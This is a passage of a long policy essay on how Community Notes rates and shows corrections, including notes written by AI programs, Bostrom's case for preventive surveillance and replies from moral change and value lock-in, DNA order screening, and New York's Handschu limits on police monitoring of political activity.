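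Some false claims, such as a recipe for a poisonous cure, can hurt people before debate can correct them. Meta's *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, confirms that the company still removes misinformation that is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes. The physical-harm test is much narrower than the one Facebook used in 2021. A post about a laboratory in Wuhan would rarely meet it, though a post urging revenge on Chinese neighbours might.

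### How Community Notes decides what to show

X, then called Twitter, took a different approach in January 2021, two weeks before Facebook's ban, when it began piloting Birdwatch, now called Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes that add context or corrections to a post, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). If a note scores high enough, X shows it to everyone under the post, which stays up whether or not a note appears.

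A simple vote would let the larger political camp decide. So Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe a model that separates a note's general helpfulness from its appeal to one side:

*predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n*

Here *μ* is the average tendency of raters to call notes helpful, *i_u* is how lenient rater *u* is, and *i_n* is how helpful people find note *n* after accounting for the other terms. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, *f_u*, by the note's viewpoint, *f_n*. It is positive when they match and negative when they are opposed. The software estimates the viewpoints from the ratings, with no labels for who is on the left or right, by finding the values that make the predictions fit best. A note appears if *i_n* reaches 0.40.

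Suppose that *μ* is 0.4, that all raters are equally lenient (*i_u* = 0), and that raters have a viewpoint of 1 in one camp and −1 in the other.

| Note | Ratings from camp 1 | Ratings from camp −1 | Note term (*i_n*) | Note viewpoint (*f_n*) | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | No |
| C | 1, 1 | none | 0.1 | 0.5 | No |

For note B, the model predicts 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 in the first camp and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 in the second, which fits the ratings exactly. These values fit whatever the size of the camps. If nine people from the first camp like the note and one from the second dislikes it, 90 per cent approve, but the note term is still 0.1. Birdwatch's original rule would have shown the note, because it recommended notes once 84 per cent of ratings were favourable.

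Nobody from the second camp has rated note C, so its ratings would fit just as well if everyone found it helpful. Wojcik and colleagues settle such cases by penalising large values, with a penalty five times as heavy on the helpfulness term as on the viewpoint term. The penalty is therefore smallest when helpfulness accounts for 0.1 of the missing 0.6 and viewpoint for 0.5. In effect, the software treats support from one camp as partisan until the other camp agrees.

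The penalty also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings, an effect the example leaves out. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty works like adding about nine imaginary ratings that give the note no credit. With ten real ratings, note A would score 0.6 × 10 / 19, or 0.32, and stay hidden even though everybody liked it. With 20, it would score 0.41 and appear. X now also requires a note's viewpoint to be between −0.5 and 0.5, and applies several other checks.

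### What the notes achieve, and how late they come

The notes that researchers have checked are mostly accurate. In one medical study, 97 per cent of the examined notes on Covid-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X's parent company, cite the study in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). Covid-19 vaccines are a narrow subject with good official sources, so notes on other subjects may be less accurate.

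Notes also reduce the spread of the posts they appear under. When Twitter randomly chose which users saw the notes, those who did were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or share the post. Miller and colleagues cite later studies which found that reposts fell by 46 and 62 per cent. But notes may make replies less civil. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reviews work which found that replies became about 13 per cent angrier after a note appeared.

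But most notes appear after a post has reached most of its audience. The review cites one study in which notes took 15 hours on average to be published, when a post had typically reached 80 per cent of its audience. If a note then halves the remaining spread, it prevents only about a tenth of the total. According to Laprevotte, the average delay is now 26 hours. Ordinary replies are much faster. In a study of 2.2 million posts, 99.3 per cent of the misleading ones had a reply debunking them within two hours, though a reader may never scroll down to it.

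For notes on health, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median delay of 10.4 hours before someone wrote the note and another 7.2 hours before raters reached a verdict. *Better with Experience* (2026), using newer data, found that the first delay had fallen to between six and seven hours, depending on whether the post contained images or video, but the second was about the same. Writing notes faster, or having a machine write them, does not necessarily make raters agree sooner.

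Most notes are never shown to the public. Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* describes a database of 2.18 million notes, of which 10.9 per cent were publicly visible. Meta adopted a version of the system in the United States in 2025, and about 6 per cent of notes on its platforms appear, according to Laprevotte. Many hidden notes should stay hidden because they are wrong, duplicate a better note or merely argue with the post. These percentages are therefore not error rates, and neither is the reversal rate among appeals.

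Laprevotte's analysis is more informative about notes that probably should have appeared. He took 529,847 notes that had passed every other check in his reconstruction of X's main model but fell short of 0.40. About a third of them (178,783) had good enough ratings and needed only more like them. Most were unlikely to get them, since 69 per cent of those old enough to judge received no further ratings from qualified raters after the third day. He proposes publishing a note once its support is at least as strong, and its opposition at least as weak, as that of several notes X has already published. When he replayed the data from November 2025 to August 2026, this rule would have added 35,945 notes. A broad sample of raters liked these about as much as the notes that only X's system published. A live trial might go differently, since raters would see different notes.

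Notes also cover few false claims. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found no visible note on 93.1 per cent of the false claims it studied about the 2026 American midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* that notes on Instagram covered just 3 per cent of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. Meta emphasises that it has 1.4 million contributors and that 200 million Americans saw a note in July 2026. But Mündges (2026) points out in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that 50,000 published notes is only 0.036 per contributor, and that volunteers who never see their notes published may give up.

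### Notes written by AI

X has let AI programs propose notes since September 2025, but people still do all the rating. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes shown each day had risen by 86 per cent a year later. The largest program, Community Writer, belongs to X's parent company. In June 2026 it produced 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those shown. When it and another writer both proposed a note that month, Community Writer was first 60 per cent of the time. Of the posts that ended up with a visible note, 42 per cent had notes only from AI and 30 per cent had notes only from people.

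For an independent test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), the researchers built their own AI writer and compared the 1,614 notes it published over three months with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters in the middle of the political range liked the AI notes more, by about 10 percentage points. This advantage shrank towards both extremes, and faster on the right. However, X showed 13 per cent of the AI notes, against 18 per cent of the human ones. This was partly because AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so their notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings (a median of 22, against 51 for human notes). When the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18).

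If AI can write notes sooner that both camps accept, many more corrections could arrive while people are still reading the post. But it also concentrates note writing in a few programs. Renée DiResta, a researcher who built her own AI note writer before the midterms, reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the system. Raters can reject the notes these programs write, but they can rate only the notes that get proposed.

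### Whether agreement hides correct minority views

Suppose someone had posted on Twitter in March 2021 that the WHO had ruled out a laboratory accident, and a volunteer had proposed a note quoting the director-general's statement that all hypotheses remained open. The note would have been correct, but if one camp regarded any talk of laboratories as a conspiracy theory, its members would have rated the note unhelpful, and it would have scored like note B.

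If somebody posts that the virus may have escaped from a laboratory and a volunteer proposes a note calling this debunked, that note also needs support from both camps. People who thought an accident possible could therefore have kept it off the post. They had no such protection under Facebook's rule. Requiring agreement blocks a minority's corrections, but it also stops a majority from attaching its own view to a minority's posts, and no post is removed when it fails. That makes it considerably better than a ban for an open question like this one.

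The protection disappears when both camps make the same mistake. A wrong note can then appear under a correct post and reduce its later reposts by about half. The model also places everyone on a single line of disagreement, which in practice runs roughly from the political left to the right. A few virologists who disagree with everyone else don't form a camp on that line, and their ratings count about as much as anyone else's.

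Agreement on a note is hardest to get on polarising subjects, where it would be most useful. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that accurate notes were less likely to appear the more polarising the subject was. They also cite a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, according to which 74 per cent of accurate notes about the 2024 presidential election were never shown on X.

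Raters may also start to hide their disagreement. Since September 2022, volunteers have gained points when their ratings match a note's final status and lost points when they don't, and new volunteers must earn enough points before they can write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the months before and after the change. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to notes on controversial subjects also fell by 7.5 percentage points compared with other raters.

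The researchers explain this with a simple model in which

*rating given = ρ × own judgement + (1 − ρ) × expected outcome*

and *ρ* is lower for more controversial notes. A rater who privately thinks a note deserves 0.9, but expects the crowd to settle on 0.3, will give it 0.6 if *ρ* is one half. This is Kuran's preference falsification with a very small penalty attached. It is also what March's simulation warned about, since the system can learn only from raters who haven't yet adopted its view.

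The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, midway through the period compared, and the company relaxed its standard for helpful notes around the same time. Either change could have affected who took part and how they voted. Alimohammadi and colleagues call their comparison of subjects descriptive for this sort of reason. Their remedy is attractive whatever the cause. They would give more weight to consistent raters, including those who consistently disagree with the majority. In a test on data from 2023 and 2024, this reduced the average error in predicting the following week's ratings by 5.7 per cent. The result doesn't show that the system would find the truth more often, but it suggests that X could stop rewarding conformity without making the system worse.

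A determined group can get a correct note hidden. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a post claiming, without credible evidence, that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin injections. A note refuting it appeared after about three hours. The account's owner then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and within about a day X had stopped showing it. Reporters found at least 20 similar appeals on this Telegram channel and another. Governments could organise such campaigns too, and volunteers in a repressive country might be afraid to rate honestly. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, supports the idea of notes in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, but warns about their use in repressive countries and in some elections and conflicts. In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking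 countries in Latin America.

AI writers may narrow the range of notes further. X lets an AI writer submit up to 50 notes a day if its recent notes have a net success rate of 10 per cent, and up to 500 if the rate is 20 per cent, so its operator has good reason to avoid disputed subjects. Community Writer therefore includes software that predicts whether raters will accept a draft. In the largest group of posts it examined in June 2026, it drafted notes on 76,787 and submitted notes on only 8,981. Another program monitors a note's first ratings and can delete the note after as few as three. Much of what these filters discard is surely bad, and they save volunteers a great deal of time, but software trained on past ratings cannot easily distinguish a bad note from a correct one that one camp would reject.

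X publishes every submitted note and its ratings, so anyone can look for correct notes that were never shown and ask why. The British government has allowed much less scrutiny of the posts its unit flagged. X's public record does not include drafts that Community Writer rejects before submission.

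## The case for preventive surveillance and the reply from moral change

A social media company that wrongly leaves up a post can remove it the next day, and police who miss a burglary can still look for the burglar. The best argument for early detection concerns harms so large that nobody would get a second chance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but Bostrom thinks that was luck. A future discovery, perhaps in biology, might be much easier to use. His argument runs roughly as follows:

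1. If technology keeps developing, somebody may discover a way for individuals or small groups to cause mass destruction.
2. A few people would use it even if it cost them their lives.
3. Secrecy, research bans, control of materials and threats of punishment wouldn't reliably stop all of them.
4. To survive such a discovery, a society would therefore need police who could detect and stop preparations almost without fail.

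Bostrom thinks it's an open question whether such a discovery is coming, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident it isn't. He also doesn't think surveillance would help with every danger. If two states each gain by striking first, they need a way to settle their disputes, and watching their own citizens won't provide one.

### How much surveillance the argument requires

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon. In a world of 8 billion people, that means at least 8,000 attackers. If *N* people try and the police miss each of them with probability *m*, independently of the others, then

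*chance that nobody succeeds = (1 − m)ᴺ*

If police stopped 99.9 per cent of 8,000 attackers, about eight would still get through, and about eight cities would be lost. To have a 90 per cent chance of losing no cities, police could miss only about one attacker in 76,000.

No police force comes close to this, so Bostrom imagines something much more intrusive. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" (a deliberately Orwellian name) around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and people watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, governments could watch the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He adds that the system might save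 money, because police could also use it against ordinary crime. That saving depends on using the tags for much more than preventing mass destruction.

Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners, although the system would have misjudged only one innocent person in 10,000.

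He concedes that such a system could protect despots from rebellion and help an intolerant majority impose its views. People who thought everything they said was recorded might become guarded and conventional. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. But he doubts that governments could safely wait for clear evidence of a threat, because the system would take years to build and the warning might come only hours or days ahead. They could build it early and leave most of it switched off, but he admits that this would create a ready-made tool for a future tyrant.

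Existing mass surveillance has a poor record of finding rare plots. *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) says that after Snowden's disclosures, the National Security Agency could show Congress only that its bulk collection had helped catch someone who sent $8,500 to a Somali terrorist group. Ball, who covered the disclosures, explains that the agency was collecting more than it could analyse. AI removes much of that limit, so the old record is a weak guide to what a new system could do. However, software looking for a kind of attack nobody has yet carried out would have no past cases to learn from.

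Surveillance could also make a catastrophe more likely when everybody in charge wrongly thinks a technology is safe. In 1954 American scientists expected their Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. Cameras can't detect an error like that, because nobody is plotting anything. Someone has to doubt the calculations and speak up. Bostrom mentions in a note that leaders with strong surveillance might become more or less prone to such mistakes. In his story about easy nuclear weapons, one worried physicist, Leo Szilard, raises the alarm.

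### What moral change has required

Bostrom's argument supports suppressing only acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. Schneier and Penney explain why that limit might not be enough. Same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana were once illegal, and most people considered them immoral. Many people came to accept them while they were still illegal, and the law changed later. For that to happen, a counterculture had to try them and show others that they could be acceptable. Schneier and Penney argue that the change couldn't have happened if AI surveillance had stopped these experiments.

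The history of psychology supports the reply from moral change in the case of same-sex relationships. In 1957 the American psychologist Evelyn Hooker published a comparison of 30 gay men and 30 straight men. Experts who read their personality test results couldn't tell which men were gay, and rated the two groups as about equally well adjusted. Most psychiatrists then regarded homosexuality as an illness, and every American state banned sodomy. Earlier researchers had mostly studied patients and prisoners, who gave a misleading picture of gay men in general. If the police had caught everyone who broke the sodomy laws, Hooker would have found hardly any gay men to study outside those groups.

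Deaf education is a less familiar example. In 1880 a congress of teachers in Milan resolved that schools should teach deaf children through speech rather than signs. Only one of its 164 delegates was deaf. Many schools then banned signing, often sincerely believing that it would hold children back, but the children kept signing to each other in dormitories. In 1960 the linguist William Stokoe showed that American Sign Language has its own structure, as spoken languages do. If schools had enforced the ban more strictly, the language would probably still have survived, because deaf adults could lawfully sign in their own clubs, but with fewer fluent signers to show that the teachers were wrong.

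Other reforms needed much less rule-breaking. Women in New Zealand won the vote in 1893 after a campaign of meetings and petitions, the last with nearly 32,000 signatures. British opponents of the slave trade also relied mainly on petitions, pamphlets and boycotts of sugar. The four Black students who sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, in 1960 wanted to be seen. Surveillance can harm campaigns like these by exposing the organisers early, but these campaigns didn't depend on anyone hiding a forbidden way of life.

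Some social experiments deserved suppression. In the 1970s Britain's Paedophile Information Exchange campaigned to abolish the age of consent and presented this as sexual liberation. The public could hear the argument and reject it without letting anybody try the practice, because children can't consent to sex with adults. People once condemned some things we now accept, which is a reason to ask who gets hurt by the practices we condemn today and to let people argue about the answer, but not a reason to tolerate all of those practices.

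Marijuana supports Schneier and Penney's argument less well than same-sex relationships do. So many voters have used it that perfect enforcement might have led them to repeal the ban sooner. A small minority can't count on this, because the majority hardly notices how strictly the police treat that minority. Governments can also experiment legally, as the Netherlands did when it began tolerating small sales of cannabis in the 1970s. Other governments can study the results. Schneier and Penney go too far when they write that social progress "becomes impossible". Their argument is convincing for practices that few people want to try and that others can judge fairly only by knowing someone who has tried them.

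### How a mistake could become permanent

Lock-in is the lasting entrenchment of one set of values or rulers. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, says a feature of society becomes locked in when its long-run outcome goes from being really uncertain to having far fewer likely possibilities. The philosopher William MacAskill quotes this definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) and summarises how lock-in could happen once AI can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. A dominant government could train an AI to understand and enforce a constitution, and give it control of the police and the army. The government would keep copies in several places and periodically reload the original to check whether later versions still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution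 means.

That scenario needs a ruler who wants permanence, but MacAskill describes how values could become fixed without one. Moral progress may depend on new generations growing up without all of their elders' convictions. If people can one day choose the values of AI systems, and perhaps of their own children, they may pass on the prevailing morality so faithfully that nobody questions it.

Early detection could have a similar effect without any such technology. Let *pₙ* be the chance that objectors get a particular mistake corrected in decade *n*, if it has lasted until then. Then

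*chance that the mistake survives n decades = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)*

| Chance of correction | Survives 100 years | Survives 500 years | Survives forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every decade | 35% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 1% every decade | 90% | 61% | 0% |
| 10% in the first decade, then half as much each decade | 81% | 81% | 81% |

A society that has some constant chance of correcting a mistake each decade, however small, will eventually correct it, but it may never do so if each decade without dissent makes the next objection less likely to succeed.

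Suppose doctors and officials believe that a treatment is good for children, and they kindly but promptly correct every parent who posts a doubt. Over the next decade, fewer parents hear the doubt, and AI systems that advise doctors learn from records with hardly any complaints. Officials who haven't met a reasonable critic for years find the next one even stranger. If they are wrong about the treatment, the mistake becomes harder to correct, even though everybody means well. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured how quickly *p* falls. Countries that reject the treatment could also keep *p* from falling by showing what happens to children who don't receive it.

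The claim that anything could stay locked in for millions of years is much more speculative. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, calls his own main treatment of the subject "pretty hand-wavy". The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, responds to MacAskill's earlier writing by arguing that even a power that dominated Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years. Hanson also objects that MacAskill wants a central power strong enough to halt change for a while and limit competition between values. Such a power could entrench a mistake of its own. But the worry about early detection doesn't depend on such timescales, because a mistake that lasts a century does plenty of harm.

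### Amodei's two worries

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, takes both mass destruction and mass surveillance seriously. He warns in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that a powerful enough AI could break into any computer system and make sense of all the world's electronic communications. It might then list everyone who disagreed with the government, including people who had never said so. It could find "pockets of disloyalty" as they formed and "stamp them out before they grow".

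Amodei considers domestic mass surveillance entirely illegitimate, even in a democracy. He doubts that existing American law would prevent it, because the government could probably record every conversation on public streets without violating the Constitution. AI could now transcribe those recordings and work out how loyal each speaker was. He supports new civil liberties legislation and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

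The same essay also gives a version of Bostrom's argument. Releasing a plague has so far required a biologist's training, and people with that training usually have a career and a lot to lose. Amodei fears that AI will let disturbed or fanatical people do it without that training. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that language models might already double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas. But he writes that an overreaction to bioterrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state.

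Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended Amodei's essay more for its remedies than its warnings. Its remedies for bioterrorism mostly avoid watching the public. Amodei wants AI companies to stop their models from helping with biological weapons, DNA suppliers to screen their orders, and governments to develop better air purification and faster vaccines. Filters that block such help do, however, require a company to check what its users ask. They account for nearly 5 per cent of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, so Amodei worries that competitors will drop them.

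Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that if an AI can break into every computer in the world, surveillance should be far down the list of worries. He thinks democracy could fail by default, because states would no longer need large numbers of people to work, fight or carry out orders. He may be right about very powerful AI, but much weaker systems can already identify critics, so the danger to dissent comes earlier. Ball thinks only policy and budgets now determine whether pervasive surveillance happens.

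The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* notes that Amodei accepts using similar tools against foreign autocracies. It also reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun and David Sacks, Donald Trump's AI adviser, have accused Anthropic of spreading fear to influence regulation. Amodei has a commercial interest in how governments regulate AI, but that doesn't affect his point about recording conversations in the street, which lawyers can check.

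### Searching for dangerous orders

A government can look for preparations for an attack without monitoring opinions. The cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose members released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had bought chemicals in bulk through front companies. Japanese police found traces linked to sarin near its compound months before the attack but didn't act in time. Investigators could find both clues without reading the members' letters or judging their religion.

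DNA synthesis offers a similar opportunity. Laboratories usually order DNA from specialised companies, which can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses and question the customer if they find a match. Bostrom suggests leaving synthesis to a few closely monitored suppliers instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. Yet when Amodei wrote his essay, no federal rule in the United States required screening. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. It would be odd to start reading everybody's messages before requiring suppliers to screen orders, which is a much smaller step.

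Suppose a country of 100 million people places a million DNA orders a year, and each person sends 30 messages a day. Even if the software that reads messages makes false alarms a thousand times less often, it produces about a thousand times as many of them:

| | Screening DNA orders | Reading all messages |
|---|---|---|
| Items checked per year | 1 million | 1.1 trillion |
| False alarm rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
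| False alarms per year | 1,000 | 1.1 million |
| Whose opinions the system sees | Almost nobody's | Almost everybody's |

A DNA supplier can have its orders checked without showing them to anyone. Suppose the number 2 represents an order. The supplier picks a secret power, say 3, and sends 2³ = 8 to an outside office. The office raises this to its own secret power, say 4, and sends back 8⁴ = 4,096. The supplier takes the cube root to undo its secret power, which leaves 16, or 2⁴. The office has already given the supplier a list of dangerous sequences scrambled with the same power of 4, so the supplier checks whether 16 is on it. The office has seen only the 8, and the supplier has seen only scrambled entries, so neither learns anything except whether the order matches. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work out the secrets.

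This method works for items that somebody can list in advance. Plotters can describe a plan in too many ways to list, so a government that wanted to find plots in messages would need AI to judge what each message meant. The system would then have to interpret jokes, anger and politics as well, and people would lose the privacy that simple matching preserves.

Bostrom's best reply is that screening protects only against dangers that depend on something scarce. A criminal might make DNA at home, and in his example of the glass and the battery there would be nothing to screen. This gap is real, but it doesn't justify general surveillance until we have some reason to expect a weapon that anyone can make from ordinary materials. Meanwhile, governments could screen the materials that are still scarce and develop vaccines and other defences that work whoever the attacker is.

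A narrow system can also expand. The scrambled list hides dangerous sequences from criminals, but it also hides any improper additions from the public. The damage would be limited if the list covered only DNA, since people don't express political views in DNA. But a government could add the names of customers, then check what those customers post online, and eventually flag biologists who criticise its laboratories. Each step could look reasonable to the officials who took it. Henan's officials turned a health code against bank customers in much the same way, and Britain's disinformation unit began by focusing on Russia and ended up recording the views of MPs.

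Apple ran into this problem in 2021, when it announced a plan to check photos that customers were uploading to its cloud against known images of child abuse. The system would have revealed nothing about other photos, and an image would have counted as known only if child-safety organisations under at least two governments had listed it. Critics feared that governments would demand matches for political images too, and Apple dropped the plan in 2022. Bostrom proposes a similar safeguard, in which a surveillance system works only with the permission of several independent parties. This safeguard protects people only while no single government can pressure all of those parties.

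An expiry date would also help. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a collection that includes MacAskill's essay on lock-in, lists "explicitly temporary commitments" as one way to keep society's options open. If a screening law lapsed every five years unless legislators renewed it, officials who had widened the search would have to defend the change in public.

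## Laws that limit the monitoring of political activity

The Handschu guidelines already set time limits on New York police investigations of political activity. A federal court enforces the guidelines, which grew out of a lawsuit over police files on activists.

Suppose a police analyst asks a language model to read every public post about rents in one neighbourhood and rank the twenty organisers who bring the most people to meetings. Nobody there has threatened violence. A law could stop the analyst from collecting the posts, ranking the organisers with the model, or using the ranking, for instance to decide whom officers should visit.

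### How New York's rules came about

In 1971 Barbara Handschu, a lawyer and activist, and 15 other people sued the New York City Police Department. They alleged that its intelligence unit had infiltrated political groups, used informers and compiled dossiers, and that this discouraged people from expressing unpopular views. The city settled in 1985. The settlement required police to have specific information about a crime before investigating political activity, and a board of two senior officers and one civilian oversaw these investigations.

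After the attacks of September 2001, the department told the court that these rules hampered terrorism investigations and cooperation with other agencies. In 2003, Judge Charles Haight, who had approved the settlement, let the department replace them on the condition that it adopt a version of the FBI's more permissive guidelines (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2003). The board lost its detailed oversight. After learning that officers had questioned arrested anti-war protesters about their politics, Haight made the new guidelines part of a court order.

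In 2007 Haight ruled that the plaintiffs' lawyers could get help from the court only if the police had a policy of breaking the rules or broke them systematically and repeatedly. STOP's *Handschu Consent Decree* (2019), by a group that campaigns against surveillance, argues that this let the police ignore the agreement as they saw fit. In 2011 journalists revealed that police had been monitoring Muslim neighbourhoods, mosques and student groups. The plaintiffs' lawyers went back to court, and others filed a second lawsuit.

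### What the 2016 audit found

While the two sides negotiated, the city's inspector general for the police checked whether investigators had followed the rules. OIG-NYPD's *An Investigation of NYPD's Compliance with Rules Governing Investigations of Political Activity* (2016) examined a random sample of cases closed between 2010 and 2015. More than 95 per cent of the files mainly concerned Muslims or political activity associated with Islam. Every file gave enough reason to open an investigation, but the auditors found many violations after that point:

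- Police renewed 53.5 per cent of investigations late, and the average gap was 22 days.
- They renewed permission to use informants and undercover officers late 57.3 per cent of the time, with an average gap of 31 days.
- No request to use an informant or undercover officer explained what that person would do. Nearly all the requests contained the same stock text, and the same typing error had survived in it for more than a decade.
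- No request to extend a preliminary inquiry gave specific reasons for continuing without a reasonable indication of a crime.

NYPD (2016) replied that a late renewal didn't prove that anyone had investigated during the gap, and that the auditors had never asked whether anyone had. This is a fair point about individual cases, but the department had also told the auditors that investigations generally continued while a renewal was overdue. It defended the vague requests by arguing that more detail about informants could compromise security.

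Civil liberties lawyers thought the audit was too lenient. The ACLU states in *NYPD Ignored Court-Imposed Rules While Spying* that its lawyers had seen police records and often found no valid reason to open or extend a case. The auditors hadn't reinvestigated any cases, so they could judge whether the written reasons were sufficient but not whether those reasons were true. Their sample also left out cases that were still open, including any that police had kept going for years without good reason.

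The audit influenced the settlement. Haight rejected the first proposal in October 2016, and the National Lawyers Guild's *Judge Approves Enhanced Surveillance Rules Following Disclosure of NYPD Muslim Surveillance Program* quotes him on the department's "systemic inclination" to ignore rules protecting free speech and religion. The proposal would have put a civilian on the committee that reviews investigations, but the rules that police had routinely broken were outside that committee's remit, according to Lawfare, a legal publication. The following March, Haight approved a stronger version in *Ruling and Order on Proposed Revised Settlement Agreement* (2017), writing that the first had left the civilian close to "muzzled impotence".

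### How the rules work now

The guidelines require more evidence for more intrusive investigations. Officers can briefly check any lead that suggests a possible crime. A preliminary inquiry needs a factual allegation, which can be unverified. A full investigation needs facts that reasonably indicate a past, present or future crime, which is much less than police need for a search warrant. The guidelines let officers look into somebody who tries to obtain a dangerous toxin for no apparent reason, even without evidence of how the person intends to use it.

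The 2017 settlement tightened most of the other parts:

| | 2003 rules | 2017 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Total length | No overall limit if police keep renewing | Normally 18 months for a preliminary inquiry, 3 years for a full investigation and 5 years for a terrorism investigation |
| Informants and undercover officers | 120 days at a time, if they are the most effective method | 90 days at a time, if less intrusive methods wouldn't work in time |
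| Race, religion and ethnicity | No specific rule | May not be a substantial or motivating factor |
| Outside review | A board with one civilian member checks records | A civilian lawyer attends the monthly meetings and can report violations to the judge |

A senior police official must approve each investigation and renewal in writing. This requirement made the audit possible, because the auditors could compare the dates on the forms with the deadlines.

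The civilian lawyer must never have worked for the department. The mayor appoints this person and can abolish the position only after showing the court that police have gone three years without systematically breaking the rules. The lawyer can object to an investigation but can't stop it.

The reported results since then are much better. The *Seventh Annual Report of the Civilian Representative* (2026), which covers February 2024 to February 2025, found that police had met every deadline, and the representative made no formal objections. New investigations rose by 17 per cent, but the guidelines forbid the representative to publish how many there were, so the public can't tell how many cases that added. The terrorism investigations that closed that year had lasted almost 11 years on average, twice the normal limit, though investigations of designated foreign terrorist groups are exempt from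 it.

A year without objections could mean that the police now bring only good cases, as the representative believes, or that one lawyer who hears only the department's account rarely has grounds to disagree. The requirement of a factual basis also gives little protection to a protester who has committed a minor offence. *NYPD Used High-Tech Surveillance to Find Gaza Paint Splatter Protester, Docs Show* (Frances, 2026) describes the resources that police devoted to finding someone who threw paint on a statue at Columbia University.

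### Whether New York's rules cover the ranking

Under NYPD's *Guidelines for Investigations Involving Political Activity*, a rent campaign is political activity, so police couldn't investigate the organisers without some factual sign of a crime. But to prevent crime, officers may search the internet and read forums without any such sign, as any member of the public could. They may also research general topics, as long as they don't search for people by name. An analyst therefore needs a reason to search for organisers by name, but may not need one to search for "rents" using software that supplies the names, even though both searches could produce the same list.

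Keeping the list is harder to justify, because police may not maintain files on people solely to monitor activity that the First Amendment protects, though the department could argue that the list also helps it plan for crowds. The rules are clearer about public meetings. An officer who attends one to look for signs of terrorism may keep only information that relates to possible unlawful or terrorist activity. The permission to read online posts has no such condition. So the officer couldn't keep a list of who spoke at the tenants' meeting, but might be able to keep a list of who posted about it.

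The civilian representative might never see the ranking, because the committee reviews requests to open, extend or close investigations, and software can sort through posts before anybody makes a request. The department told the representative that its social media tools don't generate leads by themselves. But the tools belong to private companies, and the representative found that the police had "very limited insight" into the keywords those companies use.

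The organisers would also struggle to enforce the rules. The settlement protects nearly everyone in the city who takes part in lawful political, religious, educational or social activity, but the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation of Settlement and Order* (2017) lets only the original plaintiffs' lawyers bring claims that police violated the guidelines. Those lawyers would need evidence of a policy or of repeated violations, and the organisers may not know that the ranking exists.

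### Federal limits in the United States

The FBI's rules also followed a scandal. In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies and found that FBI headquarters had built up more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files. Agents had secretly tried to break up lawful groups and had sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself. The FBI had also investigated the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, for about 25 years to see whether Communists influenced it, despite early evidence that the NAACP avoided Communists. An expiry date would at least have required someone to justify continuing that investigation.

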